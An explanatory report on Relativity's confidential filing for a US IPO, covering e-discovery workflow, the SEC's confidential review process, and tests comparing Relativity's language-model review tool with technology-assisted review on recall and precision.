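# Relativity's confidential filing for a US initial public offering

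## What did Relativity announce, and what does the company do?

Relativity is a software company in Chicago. Lawyers use its main product, RelativityOne, to search and sort the large collections of electronic documents gathered in lawsuits and investigations. On 19 March 2026, Relativity (2026) announced in a press release that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement on Form S-1 to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a first formal step towards selling its shares to the public. The SEC reviews the disclosures of companies making such sales. Relativity would sell Class A common stock, but had not yet determined how many shares it would offer or in what price range. The sale depended on the SEC completing its review and on "market and other conditions".

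An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. Before an IPO, the shares belong to founders, employees and private investors, who have few ways to sell them. Investment banks act as underwriters, helping the company set a price and line up the first buyers. The money goes to the company if it issues new shares, and to the existing owners if they sell some of theirs. Relativity did not say in its announcement which of these it intended. It also did not explain the "Class A" label, which usually means that a company has at least one other class of share, often with different voting rights.

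Form S-1 contains the prospectus, which includes the company's accounts and describes the risks. In a confidential filing, SEC staff review a draft of the form before the public can see it. This lets companies prepare "away from public market scrutiny", as Srivastava (2026) wrote for Reuters.

The announcement was so brief partly for legal reasons. Relativity issued it under Rule 135 of the Securities Act of 1933, which says that a notice of a planned offering does not count as an offer to sell if it keeps to a short list of facts. The company cannot name its underwriters in such a notice, but Bloomberg Law's *Silver Lake-Backed Relativity Confidentially Files for US IPO* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase were among the banks working with Relativity. *Relativity Confirms Proposed IPO Registration, But Is This A Good Time?*, from the trade news site Artificial Lawyer, quotes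 the company's caution that "a confidential submission does not confirm that an IPO will occur".

### How a legal matter moves through e-discovery

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents that the other side is entitled to see. Most of those documents are now electronic, and e-discovery is the work of finding, reviewing and handing them over, in lawsuits and investigations. Ordinary office work produces a large volume of them. An employee who sends and receives 100 emails each working day accumulates about 25,000 a year, so a dispute that involves 40 employees over three years starts with about three million emails, not counting attachments or chat messages. In a profile of Relativity, one of its customers, Microsoft lists WhatsApp messages and police body camera footage alongside emails and spreadsheets.

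Most matters are smaller than that. In *kCura to Relativity*, Relativity's founder, Andrew Sieja, reported in August 2017 that customers had loaded more than 14 billion documents into the software so far that year, and that it held more than 150,000 active matters. That averages a little over 90,000 new documents per matter, and a few enormous cases probably raise the average.

Suppose a distributor sues a manufacturer for cancelling a contract. The manufacturer must first preserve the evidence. Its lawyers send the employees who dealt with the distributor a legal hold, which is a written instruction not to delete anything relevant, and the IT department switches off automatic deletion on their accounts. A court can penalise a company that fails to preserve this material.

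The next step is collection, in which technicians copy mailboxes, shared folders, chat archives and sometimes phones. They log who handled each copy so they can answer any later charge of tampering. Much of this data sits in other companies' systems, and Relativity builds connections to them. In September 2026, for example, Relativity and Smarsh, which archives business communications, announced a direct connection from Smarsh's archive to Relativity's platform, according to Relativity's *Newsroom* (2026). Once the data is in the platform, the software extracts the text, dates, senders and recipients and removes duplicates. The lawyers then narrow the data further by date range or search term.

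The remaining documents go to document review, in which people or software decide whether each document is relevant to the matter and whether the law protects it from disclosure. An email in which the manufacturer's sales director asks the company's lawyer whether the cancellation is legal is highly relevant, but attorney-client privilege allows the manufacturer to withhold it. Reviewers record each decision as a tag on the document. At 50 documents an hour, reviewing half a million documents takes 10,000 hours, or a year's work for about five people.

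Relativity aims its AI products mainly at this step. Relativity (2026) reported in a 9 March release that the law firm Foley & Lardner had used one of them to review half a million documents in under a week. This account comes from the vendor and a satisfied customer, and the release has no figure for how many relevant documents the review missed.

Finally, the manufacturer hands over, or "produces", the relevant unprivileged documents, usually with a number on each page and a list of what it has withheld. The distributor produces documents too, and the manufacturer's lawyers have to search those for useful evidence. Similarly, after the first review in its matter, Foley & Lardner's team compared the outgoing and incoming documents to find where the parties' accounts matched or conflicted.

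### From consultancy to cloud platform

Sieja founded Relativity in 2001 as kCura, combining "k" for knowledge with a Latin root that he says means management. It began as a consultancy that built collaboration and knowledge-management tools. Above the Law (2017) recounts that the company built an e-discovery system for Foley & Lardner in 2004 and began selling the software to other firms only in 2007. Sieja says the timing was lucky because discovery was going electronic and the volume of data was rising steeply. The company gave up consulting to focus entirely on the product, which it called Relativity.

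On 28 August 2017, kCura announced that it was taking the name of its product, Relativity (Relativity, 2017). Sieja explained in Bloomberg Law's *Eyeing Expansion, Chicago E-discovery Company Rebrands* (2017) that the Relativity brand had long ago become better known than kCura, a name left over from the company's knowledge-management days. The company then had more than 750 staff.

Law firms and service providers originally ran Relativity on their own servers, but the company was already making the harder change to the cloud. In 2016, AJ Shankar, the chief executive of the rival company Everlaw, argued that kCura was tied to decisions from "before the cloud was around". Shankar had an interest in saying so, but he identified a real problem for an established vendor. The company responded with RelativityOne, a cloud version that it runs and updates centrally and that customers reach over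 the internet. It renamed RelativityOne as Relativity aiR on 16 September 2026.

Many firms preferred to keep evidence on their own premises rather than in the cloud, for security and control, as LawNext's *Putting a Nail in the Coffin of Its On-Prem Product* (2025) noted when Relativity set a deadline. From 1 January 2028, customers must create new matters in the cloud, with limited exceptions for some places and uses. Relativity will still support older matters on customers' servers, but its *Server Support Policy* bars customers from repurposing an existing workspace (the separate area that holds one matter's documents), which would otherwise let them avoid the rule.

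Relativity said that more than 75 percent of its business was in RelativityOne when it announced the deadline in early 2025. About a year later, the chief executive, Phil Saunders, put the share at about 79 percent in a text that Conventus Law (2026) republished. Relativity did not specify whether "business" in these percentages means revenue, customers or something else. If the share kept rising by four points a year, roughly an eighth of the business would still be on customers' servers when the deadline arrived. The deadline may well speed up the move, but it also carries a risk, because firms that have to move their work anyway have a reason to look at Relativity's rivals.

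Saunders became chief executive around the end of 2022, according to Above the Law's *Relativity Offers Key AI Products at No Extra Charge* (2025). Sieja was executive chairman from 2019 to 2024 and was still on the board when the company filed, according to Global Legal Post's *Legal data intelligence firm Relativity confidentially files for US IPO*.

### Who uses the software

Large US law firms are the best-documented group of customers. Silver Lake, the private equity firm that invested in Relativity in 2021, said at the time that 198 of the Am Law 200, a ranking of the highest-earning US law firms, used Relativity, and that 168 of them used the cloud version. Relativity still reported 198 in January 2024, in *Couling's expertise to steer growth, customer commitment*. Almost no firms in that group are left to sign up, so growth there has to come from firms putting more data into the platform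 or paying more for what they do with it.

Corporate legal departments use the software. Its Microsoft Marketplace listing suggests that they handle small jobs such as internal investigations and legal holds in-house and scale up for the occasional very large case. According to an older article republished by ComplexDiscovery, the legal departments of 73 of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, used the software.

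Government agencies, including the US Department of Justice, use Relativity's software for litigation and investigations. They also use it to answer Freedom of Information Act requests, for which officials must find the records a member of the public has asked for and remove what the law lets them withhold. In June 2026 Relativity launched a separate product for these requests.

Relativity's customers include service providers, which are specialist companies that run e-discovery for law firms and corporations. They often do this work on Relativity's platform, so they are also a sales channel for it. One of them, Consilio, renewed its contract for several years in September 2026. Outside companies have also built more than 75 applications for Relativity, according to ComplexDiscovery's article.

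The most recent totals are from June 2026, when *Reimagining Legal* (Brown, 2026) reported 242,000 users in 31 countries, 370,000 workspaces and 93 petabytes (93 million gigabytes) of data. Chris Brown was then Relativity's chief product officer and became president in July. The user and country counts are lower than those from January 2024, when the company claimed more than 300,000 users in approximately 40 countries. It may have lost users since then, or it may have changed how it counts them, for instance by leaving out people who use the software on their own firms' servers.

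The data totals jump in the other direction, from over 39 petabytes in RelativityOne in Saunders's early 2026 text to the 93 petabytes that Relativity (2026) dates to April of that year. Customers moved only about 0.6 petabytes from their own servers to the cloud in the second half of 2025, so a real increase of 54 petabytes within a few months is unlikely. More plausibly, the two figures use different definitions of data "under management". They show that Relativity is large, but an investor could not calculate a growth rate from them.

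### The rebranding and the 55 percent figure

On 9 March 2026, ten days before it announced the filing, Relativity, which had presented itself mainly as an e-discovery company, began calling itself a "legal data intelligence" company. An industry project that began in 2022, in which Relativity takes part, uses the same term. It covers litigation and investigations along with several other kinds of work. After a data breach, for example, a company has to search the stolen files to learn whose personal details were in them and whom it must notify. Under privacy laws, individuals can ask an organisation for the data it holds about them, which the organisation then has to find. These jobs need much the same tools as a lawsuit. In a post about the new brand, Relativity said that e-discovery "remains foundational".

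The company's main evidence for the change was that matters other than litigation account for more than 55 percent of the data coming into RelativityOne. The legal journalist Bob Ambrogi quoted this statistic in reporting the filing. It would matter in an IPO because a company that serves many kinds of legal work has a larger possible market than one that depends on lawsuits.

The statistic measures the volume of incoming data, not revenue or the amount of data the platform holds at any one time. In a hypothetical case, customers load 55 terabytes for breach responses and keep them for three months, and load 45 terabytes for lawsuits and keep them for two years. Lawsuits then account for 45 percent of the incoming data but about 87 percent of the storage used over time. If customers pay for storage by the month, or pay extra for the long work of review, most of the revenue could still come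 from lawsuits. Breach work could just as easily bring in more if customers pay a higher price for it because it is urgent. Relativity has published nothing that would show which brings in more revenue.

The definition is also a problem, because Relativity counts internal investigations and regulatory inquiries as "non-litigation" work, though lawyers have long treated both as ordinary e-discovery. Some of the 55 percent is therefore the company's traditional business under a new heading. The company also describes the figure inconsistently. In the piece that Conventus Law republished, Saunders applied the same percentage to the "projects" that customers were running. A breach response with a terabyte of files and an access request with a few hundred emails each count as one project, so a share of projects would match a share of data only by coincidence. Relativity also published no figure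 for an earlier year alongside the 55 percent, so it is unclear how much of the change is recent.

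## What does a confidential filing start, and how far has this one got?

A confidential filing starts a private exchange between a company and SEC staff about what the company must disclose to investors. It does not commit the company to selling any shares, and it sets no deadline. Relativity announced its filing on 19 March 2026. By early December there was no sign of a public Form S-1, a price range, a listing date or a withdrawal. Most of the procedure is private, so Relativity may be closer to a listing than it appears, or it may have given up.

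### From the first draft to the first trade

The company first submits a draft Form S-1 through EDGAR, the SEC's online filing system, which keeps drafts off its public pages. The draft should be substantially complete, but nobody has to sign it and the company pays no registration fee yet, as SEC staff explain in *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024). In a cover letter, the company agrees to publish its drafts later if it goes ahead with the offering.

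SEC staff who specialise in the company's industry then read the draft. They look for disclosure that conflicts with the rules or is unclear, and may send the company written comments, according to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019). A comment can ask for an explanation or a change to the document. For example, the staff might ask Relativity how it defines data "under management". They do not judge whether the shares are a good investment, and their review does not guarantee that the disclosure is accurate.

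The company answers each comment by letter and submits an amended draft, which may prompt more comments. No rule limits the number of rounds. Lawyers planning an IPO commonly allow about four weeks for the first comments and about two weeks for each later set, with two or three rounds in all. In the latest year covered by Deloitte's *1.4 Comment Letters per Review and Days to Complete a Review*, SEC reviews in general took an average of 54 days from the first comment letter, up from about 48.

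When few comments remain, the company files the S-1 publicly. This version needs signatures, signed audit reports and the registration fee, and the company must release all its earlier drafts with it. It must then wait at least 15 days before starting the roadshow, the meetings where executives and bankers market the shares to investors. If there is no roadshow, the registration statement cannot take effect until the 15 days have passed. The wait was 21 days, as Posner noted in *SEC Posts FAQs re Confidential Submission of Registration Statements*, until Congress shortened it in 2015. SEC staff can make exceptions. Just before a government shutdown at the end of January 2026, they offered to let companies that had resolved the staff's comments go ahead early.

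Companies usually add a price range to the S-1 as the roadshow opens. Over the next week or two, the banks collect orders from investors, who say how many shares they want and at what price. Once the company has resolved the SEC staff's comments, it can ask the agency to declare the S-1 effective, which makes it legal to complete the sales. The SEC posts a notice of effectiveness on EDGAR. The company and its underwriters usually set the final price on the evening of the day the S-1 becomes effective, and the shares start trading the next morning.

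### Who may file confidentially

Companies once had to file their first registration statement and every amendment publicly, according to Goodwin's *SEC Staff Expands Draft Registration Statement Accommodations* (2025). The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 created an exception for "emerging growth companies", a category that now covers most IPO candidates with annual revenue below $1.235 billion. SEC staff extended a similar exception to all companies from 10 July 2017, as described in *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017).

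The SEC staff widened the policy again in March 2025, mainly to help companies that were already public. Those companies could previously file privately for later share sales only within a year of their first registration, according to Squire Patton Boggs. Companies planning an IPO gained less because they could already file privately. They may now leave their underwriters' names out of the first draft, as Goodwin's *The SEC Staff Enhances Draft Registration Statement Accommodations* (2025) explains.

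Relativity has not said whether it is an emerging growth company, a status that affects how well the law protects its draft. The JOBS Act makes an emerging growth company's draft confidential. Other companies rely on the SEC staff's policy, and the SEC advises them to request confidential treatment separately, in case someone asks for the draft under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). SEC staff also warn that announcing the offering may affect whether the agency can refuse such a request. If Relativity is not an emerging growth company, its press release may therefore have weakened the draft's protection a little, although FOIA separately exempts confidential commercial information.

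Neither of the two sets of rule changes that came up in 2026 altered the steps for Relativity. In September, SEC staff extended private review to some issuers of asset-backed securities, investments that pay out from pools of loans or similar assets. The staff kept the 15-day wait, according to Deloitte's *SEC Extends Draft Registration Statement Accommodations to Certain Issuers of Asset-Backed Securities* (2026).

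The other changes would matter more to Relativity after a listing. On 19 May the SEC proposed letting many more companies use Form S-3, a shorter registration form for companies that are already public, according to Juarez, Pinedo and colleagues in *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*. Manatt's *SEC Proposes Significant Changes to Advance "Make IPOs Great Again" Agenda* (2026) describes a companion proposal that would give newly public companies a longer period of lighter regulation. Both were still proposals at the end of October. If the SEC adopts them, being public could cost Relativity less and selling more shares later could be easier, but the company would still have to complete the review of its first S-1.

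### What Relativity could say, and to whom

US law forbids a company to offer shares to the public before it files a registration statement, and the SEC does not count a confidential draft as a filing. Until Relativity files publicly, it must be careful about how it promotes itself. If its chief executive praised the planned shares in an interview, for example, that could be an illegal offer.

Rule 135, which Relativity used for its announcement, lets a company give its name, the type and amount of the securities and their basic terms. The company may also say how much existing shareholders will sell, when it expects the sale and, briefly, how and why it is making the offering. Relativity gave no expected date or purpose, and did not say whether existing shareholders would sell. The rule would have allowed all three, so it only partly explains why the announcement was so short. Relativity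 may not have settled these points, or may have preferred to keep them private.

A company can say more once it has filed publicly. When the AI company Anthropic (2026) announced its public S-1 on 26 October, it named Nasdaq as its exchange, gave its ticker symbol and listed two banks that would supply the prospectus. It had not yet set a price range either.

A company can also speak privately to large investors before it files anything in public. The JOBS Act gave emerging growth companies this right, and the SEC extended it to all companies in 2019 through Rule 163B. The investors must be qualifying institutions, such as funds that own at least $100 million of securities. Relativity's executives could show a fund manager the company's growth figures and ask what price the fund might pay. If several funds gave disappointing answers, Relativity could postpone the offering without the public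 learning why. It has not disclosed whether it has held such meetings.

### What confidentiality gives the company and costs outsiders

A confidential filing lets a company delay revealing sensitive information until it is almost ready to sell shares, and perhaps avoid revealing it at all, as Cooley (2025) explains. For Relativity, that information would include its accounts and probably how much it depends on particular products or groups of customers. Everlaw and other rivals could use this information when competing for the same law firms. Delays are also less embarrassing, because outsiders can't see a target date slip.

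Confidential filing gives investors less time to study the company. Under the older procedure, they could follow an offering from its first filing, but now they may see nothing until 15 days before the roadshow. The company must then release all its drafts together, so investors can compare the first with the last and see, for example, whether Relativity changed its definition of "non-litigation" work.

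The staff's comments might explain such a change, but the SEC publishes its comment letters and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after the registration statement takes effect. By then the shares have usually been trading for about four weeks, so IPO investors buy without having seen the letters or replies.

Customers also can't see Relativity's accounts while the draft S-1 is confidential. A law firm that is moving its matters to Relativity's cloud, or signing a contract for several years, would normally want to know whether the company is financially sound, and a public S-1 would help it judge.

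A company that abandons its draft before filing publicly never has to publish it. It owes no SEC registration fee, though it will still have paid lawyers and auditors. The SEC staff's comment letters normally stay private too, because the registration statement never takes effect. If the company withdraws after filing publicly, its S-1 stays on EDGAR, where competitors can read it.

### Why a waiting draft goes out of date

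A company that waits for the market to improve before going public must keep the financial statements in its S-1 current. Under the SEC's accounting rules, the latest balance sheet in an IPO prospectus must generally be less than 135 days old when the registration statement takes effect. The rules allow some extra time after the end of a financial year, while auditors finish their work.

If Relativity's financial year ends on 31 December, as most US companies' years do, its 2025 accounts would have been recent enough for a registration statement that took effect by 14 May 2026. After that, it would have needed accounts to 31 March, usable until 12 August, and then accounts to 30 June, usable until 11 November. An offering in December would need accounts to 30 September, which would be usable until about mid-February 2027, when Relativity would need audited accounts for the whole of 2026.

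Anthropic had to make this kind of update. Its October S-1 covered the first half of 2026, and on 2 November it added results for the nine months to 30 September, according to press reports that Tsai collected in *Anthropic S-1* (2026). Without the new figures, its June balance sheet would have been too old when it priced its shares on 18 November.

The SEC says its staff let a company leave financial information out of a draft if it reasonably believes it will not need that information by the time it files publicly. This can spare the company from preparing accounts that newer ones will soon replace.

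The rest of the document also goes out of date. Since March, Relativity has renamed its platform and appointed a new president. It has also connected the platform to AI assistants from several other companies, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, according to Relativity's newsroom. A draft from March would need revising to cover these changes, which could prompt new questions from SEC staff. Delay therefore adds expense and work, but a company that keeps its draft current can move quickly when it decides to sell shares.

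### What "Class A" suggests about control

The "Class A" label suggests that Relativity has, or plans to create, a second class of share, but it does not show how many votes each share will carry or who will hold the other shares.

Share classes can separate ownership of a company from control of it. Anthropic sold Class A stock to the public, but its founders hold power through a separate Class F share, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. According to a report that Tsai quotes, the seven founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on shareholder matters, so people who bought Class A shares cannot outvote them.

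But the letters have no fixed meaning. At Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, Class A shares carry far more votes than Class B shares. Some companies create a second class mainly for tax reasons. In one common arrangement, the earlier owners keep their economic stake in a partnership beneath the listed company and receive Class B shares that carry votes but no right to dividends. Each share of either class may have one vote, in which case the earlier owners' share of the votes is no larger than their economic stake.

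Any of these arrangements would fit Relativity's announcement. Its public S-1 would have to describe each class's rights and list the largest holders. Until that document is published, the label is weak evidence about who would control the company.

### How soon could Relativity have listed?

The table below compares an early but realistic schedule for Relativity, starting on 19 March, with Anthropic's. All of Relativity's dates except the first are estimates that assume two rounds of comments, company replies within two weeks and a short roadshow.

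| Step | Relativity, if it had moved quickly | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Announces confidential filing | 19 March 2026 (actual) | June 2026 |
| Receives first SEC comments | About 16 April | Not public |
| Submits amended draft | About 30 April | Not public |
| Receives second comments | About 14 May | Not public |
| Files S-1 publicly | About 1 June | 26 October |
| May begin roadshow | 16 June | 10 November |
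| Sets final price | About 25 June | 18 November |
| Starts trading | About 26 June | 19 November |

On this schedule, Relativity could have listed in late June, about 14 weeks after its announcement. It would have needed accounts to 31 March by then. The review would have ended on 9 June, a week before the roadshow, if it had taken Deloitte's average of 54 days from comments on 16 April. One more round of comments would probably have moved the listing into July.

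Anthropic published its S-1 between four and five months after its announcement, and its shares began trading 24 days later. On the day it filed, Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, reported that trading could begin before Thanksgiving, which fell on 26 November. Its roadshow website was online by 12 November, two days after the minimum wait ended. Anthropic planned a price of $70 to $78 a share and settled on $83, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*.

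If Relativity had moved at Anthropic's pace, it would have filed publicly between mid-July and mid-August. By 5 December, more than 37 weeks had passed since its announcement. An ordinary SEC review would probably have ended well before then, so Relativity most likely chose to wait or dropped the plan. A difficult accounting question could also have delayed the review, but there is no evidence of one.

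Anthropic is an imperfect guide to how fast other companies should move. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and investors wanted more shares than it was selling. Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026) that some bankers and lawyers complained privately that the process was unlike any they had worked on. At the other extreme, the discussion website Reddit announced a confidential filing in December 2021 and did not start trading until March 2024, so Relativity's wait of nearly nine months does not show that it has abandoned its IPO.

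### Where the offering stood in December 2026

The best direct evidence from the company is its newsroom. In recent items there, dated 25 August to 7 October 2026, Relativity announced product integrations, customer agreements and awards, and reported on its annual conference in Chicago. It did not announce a public S-1, a price range or a withdrawal.

The evidence is thinner for the two months after that. There are no known press reports of a public filing, though the legal technology press would probably have covered one. Searching EDGAR would be a stronger test, because a public S-1 would appear there. But finding nothing would not show whether Relativity was still preparing its offering or had quietly abandoned it.

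If Relativity filed publicly on Monday 7 December, it could not begin a roadshow until 22 December. Few companies try to sell shares over Christmas, so a January 2027 listing would be more realistic. Assuming a calendar financial year, accounts to 30 September would be recent enough until mid-February. After that, Relativity would have to wait for its audited 2026 accounts, which could push the listing into March or later. In either case, the public would probably see the S-1 about three weeks before trading began.

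## How does Relativity's AI sort documents, and how well does it work?

Relativity offers two ways to automate document review. Technology-assisted review (TAR), the older method, trains a classifier on lawyers' decisions about individual documents. The newer product, aiR for Review, uses a large language model (an AI model trained on very large amounts of text) to assess each document against written instructions. In published tests, aiR for Review and its prototype found roughly 84 to 96 percent of the relevant documents, but they often marked many irrelevant ones as relevant too. They found more of the relevant documents than teams of contract lawyers did, but it is much less clear that they outperform a well-run TAR review.

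### How technology-assisted review works

In the earlier example, a distributor is suing a manufacturer for cancelling a contract. The manufacturer's lawyers read a few hundred documents and tag each one as relevant or not. A classifier, a program that learns to sort items into categories, then identifies which words and phrases are more common in the relevant group and uses them to score every untagged document. An email about the contract's termination clause would score high, and a canteen menu would score low.

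The software sends the highest-scoring documents to reviewers first. As reviewers tag them, the classifier retrains on their decisions and rescores the rest, so its predictions should improve. This method is called continuous active learning. Douglas Forrest, who has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in several large cases, describes it in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists. He considers it probably the most widely used technology for large reviews.

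The lawyers use a stopping rule to decide when to end the review. Early on, perhaps 60 of every 100 documents that reach the reviewers are relevant. Later, only two or three may be, and the lawyers decide that reading further is not worth the cost. They then check a sample of the unread documents for anything important. A person has read nearly every document that the manufacturer hands over, and the saving comes from the documents left unread.

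### How aiR for Review works

A lawyer using aiR for Review starts by writing instructions, which Relativity calls prompt criteria. These summarise the dispute, list important people and terms, and explain what makes a document relevant. The manufacturer's lawyer might write that "Project Heron" was the internal code name for the cancellation, and that discussions of the decision to cancel are relevant but routine order confirmations are not. The software can also produce a first draft of these instructions from up to ten uploaded documents, such as the complaint.

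The lawyer then tests the instructions. Relativity's *Developing prompt criteria* recommends starting with 50 documents, some relevant and some not, and comparing the model's decisions with human ones. If the model misses emails about Project Heron, for example, the lawyer might explain the code name more clearly and run the test again. Once the results match reasonably well, the lawyer tries another 50 documents, and eventually runs the instructions on the whole collection.

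The software sends the model one document at a time. For each document, the model returns a score:

- 4: highly relevant
- 3: relevant
- 2: borderline
- 1: not relevant
- 0: clearly irrelevant or without useful content

It also gives a written reason and, for relevant and borderline documents, quotes supporting passages. It then names assumptions or missing facts that could reverse its conclusion, according to Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results*. The lawyers choose the lowest score that counts as relevant. A cutoff of 2 catches more relevant documents than a cutoff of 3, but usually more irrelevant ones too.

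According to Relativity's *aiR for Review* guide, the model does not learn from one document to the next. It therefore can't use one email to interpret another. If the sales director wrote only "go ahead with what we discussed", that message might be the decision to cancel the contract, but the model couldn't identify it as such from the message alone.

On 25 September 2026, Relativity listed five OpenAI models behind its AI products: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, and the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. Relativity runs them through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. It did not specify which ones aiR for Review uses. The company warns that its updates can change the results even when a customer keeps the same instructions, so an accuracy test may not describe the product a few months later.

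Customers can combine the two methods. Relativity still offers a classifier that learns from reviewers' decisions, and says adding aiR for Review can speed up that work.

### Recall, precision and elusion

Suppose a collection contains 100,000 documents, of which 5,000 are relevant. The software marks 8,000 as relevant and is right about 4,200 of them.

| | Actually relevant | Actually irrelevant | Total |
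|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 4,200 | 3,800 | 8,000 |
| Set aside | 800 | 91,200 | 92,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review finds, which here is 4,200 out of 5,000, or 84 percent. Precision is the share of the documents marked relevant that actually are relevant, which is 4,200 out of 8,000, or 52.5 percent. Elusion is the share of the documents set aside that are relevant, which is 800 out of 92,000, or about 0.87 percent.

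The 800 missing documents are 16 percent of the evidence, even though the elusion rate is below 1 percent. The rate is low mainly because relevant documents are rare in this collection. If the lawyers had set aside every document unread, elusion would still have been only 5 percent.

In a real matter nobody knows the true totals, so lawyers estimate them from a random sample. If a lawyer codes 1,000 documents from this collection, about 50 will be relevant, and the software will have marked about 42 of those. The estimate of recall is again 84 percent, but it is based on only 50 documents. Its 95 percent confidence interval, which accounts for chance variation between samples, runs from about 71 to 93 percent. Halving that range would take a sample about four times as large.

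Some reviews sample only the documents that the software left unread, which can make recall look much better than it is. In Forrest's hypothetical case, reviewers tag 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and leave four million unread. Based on a sample, an estimated 80,000 of the unread documents are relevant, so recall appears to be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76 percent. But if the reviewers wrongly tagged 25,000 documents as relevant and 300,000 as irrelevant, true recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37 percent.

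O'Halloran, Grossman and colleagues found the same problem in a real review of 169,000 documents in 2024. In one comparison, they got a recall of 94 percent by sampling only the unread documents, but 65 percent when they also sampled the reviewers' decisions. They did not name the software that used the weaker check, but ACEDS identifies it as Relativity's.

The validation tool for aiR for Review draws its sample from the whole collection, which avoids this error. It still treats the human decisions in the sample as correct, according to Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation statistics*, and the company advises customers to check separately that their reviewers are consistent.

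### What the tests found

Researchers showed that software could compete with human reviewers long before large language models. In 2011, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack argued that TAR could be more accurate and more efficient than having people read everything. They used results from a public evaluation on 569,034 emails, where TAR's precision ranged from 67.3 percent (with 86.5 percent recall) to 88.4 percent (with 69.2 percent recall), according to *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026). In 2014 they found that training the classifier with continuous active learning required less human reading than training it on randomly chosen documents.

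In a 2024 study, *Beyond the Bar*, Relativity tested a prototype of aiR for Review in a live lawsuit. Omrani, Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the main parts of the instructions that senior lawyers had written for the human reviewers, who were contract lawyers. The senior lawyers then coded 547 documents, chosen by random sampling within groups, as the standard for judging both the model and the reviewers. GPT-4 had an estimated recall of 96 percent and precision of 60 percent, compared with 55 percent and 91 percent for the reviewers. The model found far more of the relevant documents, but it also wrongly marked about 67 documents as relevant for every 100 relevant ones it found, against about ten for the reviewers.

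Most of the study's authors worked for Relativity, and the study was part of the product's development. The senior lawyers could see both the model's output and the contract lawyers' decisions while they set the standard. They would work this way in practice, but it makes the comparison less reliable because a persuasive explanation from the model could have swayed them.

*Tuning GenAI Based Systems to Enhance Doc Review* (2025), by the service provider HaystackID, reports that all three operating modes it tested in aiR for Review performed strongly, but did better on different measures of accuracy. A mode that judged general relevance and specific issues together gave different results from the modes that judged them separately. An accuracy figure for aiR for Review therefore depends on the mode and the instructions as well as the model.

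The most detailed public test came from the law firm Redgrave in June 2026. It used 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid litigation and set a difficult standard for relevance. A document had to contain evidence of complying with, violating or recklessly disregarding federal rules on marketing and controlled substances. Discussing opioid sales was not enough. One team used aiR for Review, and a 24-person team used Relativity's active learning. An expert then coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either team's results, and found 73 relevant.

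In *Results Are In*, on Relativity's blog, Robert Keeling, a co-managing partner of Redgrave, reported that aiR for Review had 88 percent recall and 29 percent precision, while the active learning team had 64 percent recall and 39 percent precision. Elusion was 1 percent for aiR for Review and 3 percent for the team. The difference in recall is too large to be sampling error, because the 95 percent confidence intervals, about 78 to 94 percent for aiR for Review and 52 to 75 percent for the team, do not overlap.

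The saving in labour looks even larger, at 18 hours of lawyers' time against the human team's 1,123, but the 18 hours did not include reading the documents that aiR for Review marked. The published percentages imply that it marked about 10,000, of which roughly 7,000 were irrelevant. If the lawyers read them all before handing them over, at 50 an hour, that would add about 200 hours and bring the total to about a fifth of the human team's.

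Redgrave gave its data to Cormack and Grossman, who published a reanalysis in October 2026. They objected that the comparison scored the two methods by different rules. Active learning got credit for a relevant document only if the software found it and a contract reviewer then agreed it was relevant, while aiR for Review needed only the software's decision. Cormack and Grossman recalculated recall using the same rule for both.

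| Rule for counting a relevant document as found | Recall of aiR for Review | Recall of active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Redgrave's comparison, with a different rule for each | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| The software selects it | 87.7% | 97.2% |
| The software selects it and a contract reviewer agrees | 59.5% | 64.4% |

On this evidence, the contract reviewers caused most of the gap and the classifier caused very little. The classifier sent the reviewers nearly all the relevant documents, but they rejected about a third of those.

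The 97.2 percent recall is less impressive than it looks because active learning selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. A random selection of that size would have had a recall of about 76 percent. If the team had handed over everything the software selected, precision would have been about 9 percent. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that reviewing so many documents would probably be unreasonably expensive.

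Cormack and Grossman's more serious challenge to aiR for Review is a different classifier, which they trained on only 2,000 of the contract reviewers' decisions. It roughly matched aiR for Review at both cutoffs they considered. Once the documents were in numerical form, the classifier took eight seconds to train and run on ordinary hardware. Labelling 2,000 documents at 50 an hour would take about 40 hours, compared with the 18 hours that Redgrave's lawyers spent on aiR for Review. If this result held in other matters, the language model would save some labour and provide written reasons, but it would not find more evidence. Cormack and Grossman developed the method they were defending, so they too have a stake in the answer.

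One of their measurements favours aiR for Review. They calculated the overlap between each method's selection and the expert's by dividing the number of documents both marked relevant by the number either did. With the stricter cutoff, aiR for Review scored 0.42, compared with 0.36 for their classifier and 0.32 for the contract reviewers. With the looser cutoff, which it needed to reach 88 percent recall, it scored only 0.28. At that cutoff, documents that the software failed to process also counted as relevant.

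All these results come from one matter, one set of instructions and one team of reviewers. The opioid litigation attracted heavy press coverage, and a language model trained on that coverage may have contained more information about the case than about an ordinary contract dispute. Redgrave has kept its instructions confidential, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly.

Results can differ a lot between matters. On 1,600 documents from a company's earlier legal matter, aiR for Review achieved 83.9 percent recall and 84.7 percent precision. It missed a slightly larger share of the relevant documents than in the opioid test, but wrongly marked far fewer documents as relevant for each one it marked correctly. Its accuracy also varied with the type of document.

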